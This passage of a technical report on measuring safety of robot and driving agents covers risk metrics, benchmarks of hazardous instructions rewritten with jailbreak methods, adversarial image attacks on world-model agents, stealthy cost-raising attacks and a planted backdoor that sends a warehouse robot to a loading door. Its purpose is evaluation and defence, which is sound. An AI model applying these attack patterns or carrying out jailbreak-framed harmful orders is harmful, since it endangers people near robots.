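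*SafeDreamer* is still a common reference point. The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues uses it as the representative example of both a defence and an evaluation at the planning stage. SafeVLA-Bench and ARB4WM do not replace its numbers, because neither counts violations by agents that plan with a world model.

### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

All the limits so far concern the average episode cost, which can be the same for frequent small violations and rare disasters. Suppose robot A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while robot B has a cost of 100 in 1% of its episodes and 0 in the rest. Both average 1, so they either both meet or both exceed any limit on expected cost.

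Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of limit that can separate them. A chance constraint caps the probability that the episode cost $Z$ reaches some level $C$, so that $P(Z \ge C) \le \delta$. The other limit applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For the worst 5%, Robot A scores 1, because all its episodes are alike. Robot B's worst 5% consists of the 1% of episodes that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, which gives

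$$\frac{0.01 \times 100 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.05} = 20$$

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost of 1 or more | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of a cost of 50 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Mean of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 1 | 20 |

The chance constraint can favour either robot, depending on the level $C$. If $C$ is 1, Robot B looks a hundred times safer, and if $C$ is 50, Robot A looks perfect. The constraint also doesn't measure how far costs exceed the level, so Robot B would score the same if its bad episodes had a cost of 10,000 instead of 100, whereas its CVaR would rise. CVaR is usually more informative for measuring the risk of serious injury, while the chance constraint suits a rule under which all breaches are equally unacceptable.

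The definition needs some care when many episodes have the same cost, since it may be unclear which of them belong to the worst 5%. The standard formula avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,Z-\nu)\big]\right\}$$

Here $\nu$ is a trial threshold. For Robot B the minimum is at $\nu = 0$, where the average excess is 1 and the formula gives $1/0.05 = 20$, as before. (Some fields write the same quantity as the 95% CVaR, so a report should say in words that it means the worst 5%.)

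CVaR's practical drawback is that it relies on few observations. In 400 runs, the worst 5% is 20 runs. On average, about four of these would be bad episodes for Robot B, but chance could easily produce two or seven, and the estimate would then be 10 or 35 instead of 20. A stable estimate requires many more runs, or a way to find the dangerous situations and weight them by how often they occur.

The mean of the worst 5% of runs also needs a cost that distinguishes degrees of harm. Suppose the warehouse evaluators score each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Once 5% of runs contain one, the mean of the worst 5% is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the share rises to 50%. To measure how severe the worst runs are, the evaluators would need a graded cost, for example one that grows with the robot's speed and with how far it came inside the 0.5 m limit.

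### Collisions, near misses and needless braking

Driving research has its own measures of violations. The most obvious is the collision rate, which has two easily confused forms. Operators of cars on real roads report collisions per distance driven, while simulators that put the car into chosen situations give collisions per scenario. SafeBench, a set of simulated driving scenarios, uses the second form. It also counts ignored red lights and stop signs and measures how far the car drives off the road. It records route completion and rough driving separately, then combines all of these measures into one score. Wang and colleagues place the benchmark at the stage of action and control because it records what the car did, not the predictions behind it.

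A collision rate per scenario doesn't convert into a rate per kilometre unless one knows how often each scenario comes up. If $f_i$ is the number of times per kilometre that a car meets scenario $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance of a collision when it does, then

$$\text{collisions per km} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

If another car cuts in sharply once every 500 km and the tested car collides in 1% of those cases, sharp cut-ins contribute one collision per 50,000 km. A test consisting entirely of sharp cut-ins would report a collision rate of 1%, which reflects how well the car handles cut-ins but very little about how dangerous an ordinary drive is. Adding up the contributions from different scenarios also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to include.

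Collisions are rare enough that most tests contain few of them, so evaluators also measure how close the car came. Time to collision is the gap to the other vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}} = \frac{12\ \text{m}}{6\ \text{m/s}} = 2\ \text{s}$$

The evaluator takes the lowest value in each run and counts a near miss if it falls below a threshold, say 1.5 s. Near misses happen more often than collisions, so the evaluator can compare two versions of a car using fewer runs. But the comparison assumes that the version with more near misses would also have more collisions. This assumption is plausible when both versions drive similarly and doubtful when one brakes late but reliably.

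The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds, so it misses some dangers. If one car follows 5 m behind another, both at 20 m/s, there is no finite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 3 m in that second, leaving the follower 2 m behind and closing at 6 m/s. Even if the follower then brakes just as hard, it hits the other car a third of a second later. An evaluator therefore also needs to record the following distance or the time gap.

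Situations with the same time to collision can also differ greatly in severity. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, a car must brake at a rate of at least $v^2/(2 \times \text{gap})$, where $v$ is its speed. At 6 m/s with 12 m left, the time to collision is 2 s and the car needs only gentle braking, at 1.5 m/s². At 30 m/s with 60 m left, the time to collision is again 2 s, but the car must brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road and leaves little time for a delayed reaction. Reporting the required braking alongside the time to collision distinguishes the two cases.

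All these measures improve if the car brakes at every shadow, so the evaluator has to count needless braking too. To check a hard brake, the evaluator can restore the simulator to the moment it began and let the car drive on instead. If the time to collision stays above the threshold, the braking was needless. Needless braking annoys passengers and is also a safety risk, since a car that stops for no reason on a fast road may be hit from behind.

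### Why replayed drives can mislead

Recordings of real driving are cheaper and more realistic than simulated scenarios. The simplest way to test a car on them is to give the system the recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the path the human driver took. The system never drives in this test, so its small errors don't affect what it sees next. In real driving, a system that drifts 10 cm to the left each second soon sees a view that no human driver recorded, but the replay puts it back on the human's path at every step. The comparison also penalises safe plans that differ from the human's, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human overtook.

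A more elaborate method lets the tested car move freely while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The loop is only partly closed, because the other road users don't react to the tested car. Suppose the tested car slows from 15 m/s to 10 m/s before a crossing where the human driver in the recording kept going. The recorded car 20 m behind continues at 15 m/s and hits it four seconds later. A real driver would very probably have slowed down, so the collision is an artefact of the replay.

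Replay can also make a car look safer than it is. If the driver behind happened to brake in the recording, the tested car can cut in sharply without being hit, and the test will count this as safe driving. Recorded drives also contain few crashes or near-crashes, so a car can do well on thousands of them without facing the situations that matter most.

The same goes for the warehouse. A recorded worker walks through a robot that stands where there was none in the recording, and doesn't step aside for one that approaches. Recordings are a good source of realistic starting situations, but after that the people in the test have to respond to what the robot does. The evaluator has to make an assumption about how they respond, and should vary it to see whether the results change.

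### Household robots and the timing of precautions

A distance rule suits cars and warehouse robots because the danger depends mostly on position. In a kitchen, the order of actions can also matter. Wiping a dirty plate and then putting an apple on it is safe, but putting the apple on first contaminates the food. Either way, the apple ends up on a clean plate, so a check of the final state would miss the problem. Liu and colleagues make the general point in their security survey that a series of steps can be unsafe even when each step is safe on its own.

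*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests the timing of such precautions in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Each risk has a condition and a trigger that determines when to check it. Some conditions must be met before a risky step, such as removing stains from a plate before food touches it. The rest, which cover 75.8% of the risks, must be met after one, such as turning off the stove after using it.

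Lu and colleagues report both the success rate and the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completed it and met every safety condition it triggered. They tested agents that use vision-language models to choose from 18 basic skills based on images of the scene. With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so 58% of its successes violated at least one safety condition.

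Timing mattered a good deal. Under the same reminder, GPT-4o satisfied 81.5% of the conditions that came after a risky step and 16.7% of those that came before one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on precautions beforehand, at 30.3%. One possible reason for the gap is that a model can work out from its list of past actions that the stove is still on, but has to notice a stain or a misplaced oil bottle in the picture.

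Asking GPT-4o to list the risks before planning raised the share of safety conditions it met from 61.5% to 69.1%, but lowered its success rate from 81.3% to 53.8%. Its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%, while the share of tasks it completed unsafely fell from 47.5% to 20.0%. That is an improvement if failing a task is better than completing it unsafely, and the safe success rate alone does not capture it. When the prompt spelled out the exact safety conditions, safe success rose to 67.5%, so the model could follow many precautions that it had not identified on its own.

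The share of conditions met has a weakness too, because it counts only conditions that the agent triggered. An agent that never lights the stove isn't scored on whether it turns the stove off. With the conditions spelled out, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the conditions it triggered that apply before a risky step, but it completed only 1.8% of the tasks. For conditions that apply after a risky step, the check tests only whether a later action resolved the danger. A stove turned off immediately and one turned off only at the end of the plan both pass, so evaluators concerned about fire should also record how long the danger lasted.

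These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the agents planned with a separate world model, and nobody else moved about the simulated homes. The method still applies to the warehouse, though. If the robot must slow down before a blind corner, the evaluator should check its speed at the corner, because a check at the end of the run would only show whether it hit anyone that time.

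### When completing the task is the failure

*IS-Bench* gives its agents ordinary chores, but if somebody orders a robot to do something harmful, completing the task counts as a failure. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on such orders, using 1,350 tasks in 45 simulated indoor scenes that would harm a person, the surroundings or the robot itself. Liu, Ying and colleagues then rewrote each task with six known methods for getting round a model's refusals, producing 8,100 instructions.

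*AGENTSAFE* scores each stage separately. At the perception stage, it measures the share of relevant objects the agent recognises. At the planning stage, a language model judges whether the agent refused and whether it produced a complete plan. The rates of refusals and complete plans need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither. At the last stage, the simulator shows whether the plan worked. The paper's supplement states that a higher completion rate means better performance on normal instructions but worse safety on hazardous ones.

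The supplement's results for instructions to harm a person show what the completion rate alone leaves out. The table compares these results for two older models, in per cent.

| Model and type of rewriting | Objects recognised | Refused | Complete plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, persuasion | 59.34 | 98.25 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4, cipher | 59.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
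| Step-v1-8k, nested fiction | 86.94 | 0.00 | 54.39 | 1.75 |
| Step-v1-8k, persuasion | 87.00 | 6.14 | 51.75 | 28.95 |

The first three rows have almost the same completion rate, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 4 refused nearly every time when the attack used persuasion. When the instruction was in cipher, it neither refused nor planned, perhaps because it could not understand enough of the text. Step-v1-8k refused none of the instructions framed as fiction and produced plans for more than half of them, but hardly any of the plans worked in the simulator.

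That last kind of safety is the least reassuring. Liu, Ying and colleagues note that a plan can fail because the simulator doesn't support an action or an object is in the wrong state. The same plan might work in a real kitchen or with a more capable robot arm. An evaluator should therefore count a complete plan for a hazardous instruction as a safety failure, whether or not the simulator could carry it out.

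Better perception does not guarantee safer behaviour. Step-v1-8k recognised far more of the objects than Claude Opus 4 but was less safe. A robot must see the scene well to act safely, but seeing well also helps it follow a harmful order.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way. Its framework tests separately whether a language model refuses unsafe commands and whether it makes safe plans, and it divides planning into steps such as interpreting the goal and modelling how actions change the scene. A world model would take over the modelling step, so a separate score for that step would be useful in testing one.

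Evaluations should always report separate success rates for normal and hazardous instructions. On a set split evenly between the two, a combined rate would give 100% to an agent that carries out every instruction and only 50% to one that carries out every normal instruction and refuses every hazardous one.

### The clean runs of the warehouse test

In the invented warehouse test, the robot receives only ordinary delivery orders, so a run succeeds if the robot delivers the box. Here are the invented results of the 400 clean runs.

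| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box delivered | 352 | 16 | 368 |
| Box not delivered | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The robot completed its delivery in 368 of 400 runs, a success rate of 92%. In 16 of those deliveries it came within 0.5 m of a person, but they still count as full successes. In 4 of the 32 failed runs the robot also came that close to someone, and these count the same as the other 28, in which it only failed to arrive.

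The robot broke the distance rule in 20 of 400 runs, or 5%. This rate doesn't measure task success, and the 380 runs without a violation include 28 in which the robot delivered nothing. In the table, the violation rate is 4.3% for runs in which the robot delivered the box and 12.5% for runs in which it didn't. The difference may be chance, since the runs without a delivery include only 4 violations, but it would be worth checking in the logs whether the robot behaves worse once it is stuck or lost.

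The safe success rate is 352/400, or 88%. It is the best single measure of the warehouse's goal, but it can't be calculated from the success rate of 92% and the violation rate of 5% alone. Those rates are compatible with anything from 348 to 368 safe deliveries, depending on how many of the runs with a violation also failed. Evaluators therefore have to record both outcomes for each run. The safe success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from violations. Here the other 12% consists of 28 harmless failures and 20 runs with a violation, but 48 harmless failures or 48 collisions would give the same rate.

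None of the three rates measures severity, which the evaluators have to judge from the logged distances, speeds and contacts.

Before the test, the evaluators set a minimum of 360 clean deliveries and a maximum of 8 clean runs with a violation. The robot made 368 clean deliveries but had violations in 20 clean runs, so the claim about its behaviour without an attacker has already failed. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because a robot with a true violation rate of 2% would produce 20 or more such runs in fewer than one test in a thousand.

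## Measuring the effect of attacks on what the agent sees

In the attacked half of the invented warehouse test, the attacker alters the robot's camera images within the declared limit. The robot delivers its box in 240 of these 400 runs and comes within 0.5 m of a person in 100 (these figures are also invented). An evaluator could report an attack success rate of 40%, 37%, 25% or 22% for the same runs, depending on what the attacker was supposed to achieve and which runs are in the denominator.

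### What counts as success for the attacker

An attacker may want the robot to fail at its task, to take one particular action, or to break a safety condition. A robot that freezes in a loading bay has failed at its task but endangered nobody. A robot can also break a safety condition while completing a delivery. In their 2026 survey of agents built on foundation models, Liu and colleagues point out that the same malicious prompt can make a robot pick the wrong target, drift off course, handle something dangerously or freeze. An "attack success rate" reported without a definition of success could refer to any of these outcomes.

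The card for the warehouse test lists the attacker's goal as bringing the robot within 0.5 m of a person. The lost deliveries are therefore a side effect, which the evaluators should report separately.

If the attacker wants the robot to take a particular action, the evaluator also needs to know how often the robot takes that action without an attack. Suppose a thief wants the robot to turn into an unwatched aisle. If it turns there in 30% of clean runs and 35% of attacked runs, the attack has raised the rate by only 5 percentage points, and reporting a 35% success rate would overstate its effect.

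Counting every changed action is easier but can mislead. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often altered images changed the actions of world-model agents and how much reward the agents lost. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for an easy target, their selected attack changed 94% of the agent's actions but reduced its reward by only about 14%. In a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the attack changed 33% of the actions and reduced the reward by about 99%. For continuous controls like these, they counted any shift above a small threshold as a change, so many of the changes may have been too slight to matter.

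### How the denominator changes the rate

Each of the 400 warehouse situations has a clean run and an attacked run, so the evaluators can sort the pairs by how both runs ended. The first table sorts them by delivery and the second by violation, again with invented numbers.

| | Delivered under attack | Not delivered under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in the clean run | 232 | 136 | 368 |
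| Not delivered in the clean run | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

| | No violation under attack | Violation under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation in the clean run | 295 | 85 | 380 |
| Violation in the clean run | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Five different rates follow from these tables, and each supports a different claim.

| Rate | Calculation | Claim it supports |
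|---|---|---|
| Failures under attack | 160/400 = 40% | How often the robot fails while this attacker is active, including failures that would have happened anyway |
| Relative fall in success | (368 − 240)/368 = 34.8% | What share of its normal deliveries the warehouse loses |
| Clean successes that became failures | 136/368 = 37.0% | How often the robot fails under attack in situations it had handled |
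| Violations under attack | 100/400 = 25% | How often the robot comes too close to someone while this attacker is active |
| Violation-free clean runs that became violations | 85/380 = 22.4% | How often the attacker reaches the declared aim in situations where the robot had kept its distance |

The 40% is the least informative about the attack itself, because a robot that failed in 40% of its clean runs and was unaffected by the attack would get the same figure. The 34.8% and the 37.0% measure different quantities, and they differ because eight situations that went wrong in the clean run went right under attack. The 34.8%, which is the relative fall in success, counts those eight as successes under attack, while the 37.0% leaves them out.

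The 22.4% probably overstates the share of safe runs that the attack made unsafe. Some of those 85 situations would by chance have produced a violation in a second clean run too, and the five that changed in the other direction suggest that such chance effects occur. The net change is a better measure because chance changes in both directions cancel out on average. Violations rose from 20 to 100, or by 20 percentage points, and successes fell by 32 points. The evaluators could also run the clean half twice with different random seeds and count how many situations change their result without an attack.

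The oracle's mistakes affect the rate as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this for attacks on language models, but the formula applies to any test. If $\alpha$ is the true rate of successful attacks, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. A true rate of 5% then appears as 9.25%, and a true rate of 25% appears as 26.25%, so the measured rise is 17 points instead of 20. The error can be worse if the attack also affects the judge, for example because the judge watches the same altered images. The warehouse evaluators avoid this by taking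 positions directly from the simulator.

The choice of denominator does not affect the claim on the card, because the evaluators allowed at most 20 attacked runs with a violation and found 100.

### One score for several budgets

Each of these rates applies to only one perturbation budget. A robot that copes with changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel may fail at 16, so researchers often repeat the test at several budgets and plot the results as a curve. ARB4WM, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, reduces each curve to one number.

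The benchmark uses ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or closing a window, and ten that involve reaching, balancing, catching or moving on legs. Without an attack, its four Dreamer-type agents succeeded in 97–100% of the arm tasks and averaged 859 to 943 points out of 1,000 on the others. Zhang and colleagues then attacked each agent with five aims, added random noise for comparison, and averaged every result over 20 runs. With 20 runs, a measured success rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, so the averages over many tasks are more reliable than any single task's result.

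The score is the area under the performance curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $R(\epsilon_k)$ be the agent's performance at the tested budget $\epsilon_k$. Between two neighbouring budgets, the calculation assumes that performance changes in a straight line, so each piece of the area is the average of two performances multiplied by the gap between their budgets:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{(\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0)\,C}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\epsilon_k)+R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k)$$

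Dividing the area by the full range of budgets gives an average performance, and dividing by $C$ puts it on a common scale. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100% of runs at a budget of 0, 60% at 0.04 and 20% at 0.08. The two pieces of the area are $0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.032$ and $0.4 \times 0.04 = 0.016$. Their sum is 0.048, and dividing by the range of 0.08 gives a score of 0.6 (with $C=1$).

This score divides by a fixed number $C$, which is 1 for the arm tasks and 1,000 for the others. Although the paper calls it "clean-normalized", it does not divide by each agent's own performance without an attack, so an agent that is weaker to begin with gets a lower score even if the attack does it no extra harm. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs at every budget, including zero, scores 0.6, the same as the agent in the example, which loses four fifths of its success under attack. Dividing by each agent's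 own clean performance would give them 1.0 and 0.6.

Dividing by clean performance changes the published comparison. Under one of the five attacks, Dreamer scored 0.402 on the ten non-arm tasks and Dreamer-InfoNCE, a variant that trains its internal representation differently, scored 0.382. After dividing each score by the agent's average clean performance, the scores are 0.426 and 0.423, so nearly all of the gap existed before the attack. Dreamer-Pro, the weakest of the four, stays last after the same correction, at 0.350. Operators should use the fixed scale to judge how well a robot will work under attack, while researchers should divide by the clean result to measure how much the attack changes performance.

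The score also depends on which budgets the evaluator tests. If the test in the example had stopped at 0.04, the same agent would have scored 0.8. An average can hide the budget at which performance collapses, so the full curve should appear beside it.

### Which attacks did the most damage

ARB4WM's five aims target different parts of the agent. One pushes the policy away from the actions it would normally choose, and another makes its choice of action more random. A third lowers the agent's value estimate, its prediction of how much reward it will collect from then on. The fourth moves the state estimate away from what the clean image would have produced, and the fifth makes it disagree with the world model's prediction.

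Attacks on the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the policy more random was worst in 28, pushing the agent away from its normal actions in 12, and each of the two attacks on the state estimate in 4. Testing only the attack that pushes the agent away from its normal actions, which may seem the obvious choice, would have missed the most damaging of the five attacks in 68 of the 80 combinations.

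Zhang and colleagues say that low value estimates do damage because the agent uses them to judge imagined futures. This can't be the whole explanation, because a trained Dreamer policy picks actions from the state estimate without using the value estimate. The altered image probably shifts the state estimate towards states with low estimated value, and the agent then acts as if it were in one of them.

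The benchmark's headline averages count random noise as a sixth attack, which makes the agents look more robust to deliberate attacks than they were. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent, has a published average of 0.452 on the ten non-arm tasks. It scored 0.819 under the noise, and without that score its average falls to 0.379. Under the attack on its value estimate, it scored 0.350.

These attackers could see everything inside the agent. To test whether they needed to, Zhang and colleagues made altered images using one agent and showed them to the others, on a single reaching task. Images made with Dreamer-InfoNCE reduced the other agents' scores to about 0.24, while those made with Dreamer reduced them to about 0.45. Keeping a model secret may therefore give limited protection if the attacker can obtain a similar one. But all of these attackers could change the pixels directly. The results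 do not measure the danger from someone who can only put up a poster in the warehouse, which would have to work despite changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting, and people walking in front of it.

### When the attack happens

An attacker may be able to alter only some of the images. On four of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on every frame with attacks on half of the episode or on every second, fourth or sixth frame. The table shows average scores, calculated from the published results, for two of the agents across the five deliberate attacks. Higher scores mean less damage.

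| Frames altered | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.953 | 0.928 |

Attacks on the first half, the second half and every second frame all alter the same number of images, but attacking the first half generally hurt most. Sparse attacks quickly became less effective as the share of clean frames grew. With three clean frames after each altered one, the scores came close to those under random noise (0.954 for R2-Dreamer). Clean images apparently let the agent correct its state estimate before the error grew.

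Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks partly to errors that stay in the agent's internal memory. Early attacks could also do more harm because a simulated walker that falls during the attack still has to get up afterward, even if its memory recovers at once, and an early fall leaves more of the episode in which to lose points. Scores alone can't separate these explanations, but an evaluator could do so by restoring the agent's clean memory at the halfway point while leaving its body where it is. If performance recovers, the memory was responsible.

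The threat model should therefore specify which frames the attacker can alter, as well as the perturbation budget. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels is much weaker if limited to one frame in six than if able to alter every frame.

### Attacks that raise the cost but spare the reward

ARB4WM measures only task performance, so an attack that makes an agent dangerous without lowering its task performance would look harmless. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that such attacks exist. They studied agents trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit, and measured changes in cost and reward separately. They call an attack effective if it raises the cost, and stealthy if the reward stays the same or goes up.

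The attacks targeted simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks. In the Run task, the agent earns reward for speed but incurs cost for breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that is partly outside the safe area. The table compares clean episodes with episodes in which the attacker distorts the agent's readings to steer it towards *more* reward. Each figure averages 50 episodes from each of five trained agents.

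| Robot and task | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Cost, clean | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Four-legged, Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Four-legged, Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six cases, the agent earned more reward under attack while its cost rose from nearly nothing to between 79 and 184. An operator who watched only the car's reward would have seen an 11% improvement. The other two cases did not follow this pattern. The drone on the Circle task lost 83% of its reward, and its operator would surely have noticed.

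Pushing an agent towards more reward can make it unsafe. The optimal safe policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any policy that earns more must break the limit. An attacker who gets the optimal safe agent to behave like a more rewarding one therefore makes it unsafe. This argument requires that such "tempting" policies exist and that the attacker can change the readings enough to reach them. It also applies strictly only to an optimal agent. A more cautious agent has room to earn more without breaking the limit, and one car that Liu and colleagues had trained against attacks did so, with its reward rising from 506 to 549 while its cost stayed almost at zero.

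The usual robustness test would have missed much of this danger. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack from ordinary reinforcement learning that changes the agent's actions as much as possible. It reduced reward well but often failed to raise cost, and for the car on the Circle task it raised cost less than random noise did. This may be because a car whose actions are badly disrupted never gets near the boundary. When they limited the same attack to moments when the agent already predicted a high cost, it caused more violations while altering fewer readings. In ARB4WM, attacking every frame reduced task performance the most, but a selective schedule may be the most harmful to safety.

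These agents had no world model, and the attacker changed numerical readings instead of camera images, so the figures do not apply to the warehouse robot. The warehouse test still needs to record reward and cost together. Staff might notice violations in runs that also failed, but not those in runs that looked like normal deliveries. As with the clean runs, the totals alone do not show how many violations there were of each kind.

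### Average attacks and the worst case

A violation rate of 25% is an average over 400 situations that the evaluators chose. The attack might have a one-in-four chance of working in every situation, or it might always work in 100 of them and never in the other 300. In the second case, a real attacker who had learned to recognise those 100 situations could wait for one and succeed every time. A test that attacks each situation only once can't distinguish the two cases, so the evaluators would need to repeat the attack several times in at least some of the situations.

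Averaging over attacks causes the same problem. Let $p_{i,a}$ be the chance that attack $a$ works in situation $i$, for $N$ situations and $M$ attacks. Then

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,a}p_{i,a}\;\le\;\max_a\frac1N\sum_i p_{i,a}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\max_a p_{i,a}\;\le\;\max_{i,a}\,p_{i,a}$$

From left to right, these are the average over all attacks, the result of the best single attack, the result when the attacker picks the best attack for each situation, and the result when the attacker also picks the situation. Suppose one attack always works in dim aisles and never in bright ones, another does the reverse, and half of the aisles are dim. Each attack succeeds in 50% of situations, so the average is also 50%, but an attacker who chooses between them for each aisle always succeeds. ARB4WM's results suggest that this difference matters in practice, since each aim was the most damaging in fewer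 than half of the 80 combinations.

Repeated attempts can raise the success rate further. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 94% for $p = 0.25$ and ten attempts. But if the attack always works in a quarter of situations and never in the rest, ten attempts in the same situation still give only 25%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. In most of the settings they tried, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as the chance of success spread over more prompts. They also criticise a published comparison that gave one method a single attempt per prompt and its rival 392.

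The warehouse card lists ten attempts per image, but the attacker still gets only one run per situation. A report has to distinguish the two numbers.

Evaluators cannot try every attack in every situation, so they have to search for the harmful ones, and the quality of the search strongly affects the result. Guo and colleagues' WMAttack starts from attack settings that worked on similar tasks, tests new ones and uses the results to decide what to try next. On 20 control tasks with the same trained agents, this guided search reduced reward by 68% on average, compared with 35% for settings chosen at random. On one task, in which an arm must reach a difficult target, random choice reduced reward by only 6%, which would have made the agent look robust, while the guided search reduced it by 86%.

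The guided search took about twice as long per task (120 minutes against 59), so part of its advantage may come from extra computing. It could also choose the size of the perturbation, and it chose 10 brightness levels on every control task but between 8 and 26 on the Atari games. Its results therefore do not test a claim about one fixed limit. To test the warehouse claim, the evaluators would have to hold the limit at 8.

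Guo and colleagues report an average loss of 103% across the Atari games, which is possible because some games allow negative scores. One game, Private Eye, raised the average with a loss of 715%. Without it, the average loss is 79% for the guided search and 41% for random choice, so the search is still clearly stronger, but the agents no longer appear to lose everything. On Freeway, the loss was exactly zero with every method, but the agent may have scored nothing even in the clean game. Readers could check this if the clean scores were listed beside the losses.

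The worst case that a search reports also depends on what the search tries to maximise. WMAttack scores attacks higher for reducing the agent's reward and changing its actions, and lower for being slow. On the game Up'n Down, it selected an attack that reduced the agent's score by 71%, although it had found another that reduced it by 89%. That choice is reasonable for a quick test, but a safety evaluator who wants the worst case should rank attacks by the harm they do.

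Searching for the best attack also biases its estimated success rate upward. If an evaluator tests 50 attacks in 20 runs each, and every attack has a true success rate of 25%, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed in 9 or more runs by luck, an observed rate of at least 45%. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by retesting the most promising attacks in more episodes. The safest procedure is to choose the attack using one set of runs and report its success rate on new ones.

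Even a careful search shows only that a certain amount of harm is possible, because a better search might find more. A mathematical bound would limit the harm from above. Liu and colleagues prove one for an attacker who alters a single observation. The expected future cost can rise by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma\, C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its input, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $C_m$ is the highest possible cost of one step, $p_s$ is the greatest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 2. Liu and colleagues take the term with $p_s$ as a reason for keeping a safe distance from danger, but here it contributes at most 0.02, because the other term allows for a cost at every later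 step. The formula is also hard to use, since $L$ is difficult to determine for a large neural network and a cautious estimate can make the limit too high to be of any help.

Evaluators therefore still depend on searches, and a worst-case figure means little unless readers know how thorough the search was. For the warehouse robot, evaluators should report how many attack settings they tried, how many runs and how much computing time they gave each setting, what the search maximised, and how the chosen attack performed on fresh runs. Finding no attack that causes a violation is weak evidence of safety if the search tried five random settings, and much stronger evidence if it tried a thousand guided ones.

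## Measuring backdoors, their concealment and their persistence

A backdoor is hidden inside the model and stays dormant until its trigger appears, so the attacker doesn't need access to the camera while the robot is working, as someone altering its images would. An operator who downloads a world model to save the expense of training one could install a backdoor along with it. If the trigger is an object that never appears in the acceptance test, the test can't show what the robot will do when it sees that object.

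### Three measurements and a control

Evaluators need to measure how often the robot misbehaves when the trigger is present, and also how well it performs and how often the planted behaviour appears (the false activation rate) when the trigger is absent. On the first measure alone, a robot that misbehaves all the time would look like a perfect backdoor, even though people would quickly notice the problem.

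The card for the invented warehouse test covers only altered images, so backdoors need a separate test. Suppose the evaluators plant a known backdoor in a copy of the robot's world model to see whether their checks would catch it. When a particular sign is in view, a robot using the backdoored copy abandons its delivery and drives to the loading door. The evaluators run the 400 situations with and without the sign, using both the original model and the backdoored copy. All the figures are invented.

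| Result in 400 runs | Original model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Box delivered, no sign | 368 (92%) | 364 (91%) |
| Drove to the loading door, no sign | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Drove to the loading door, sign in view | 1 (0.25%) | 340 (85%) |

The altered robot delivers almost as many boxes as the original, so its delivery record would not arouse suspicion. The runs of the original model with the sign are a control, needed to rule out the possibility that the sign simply confuses the robot's camera.

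### From image classifiers to robot arms

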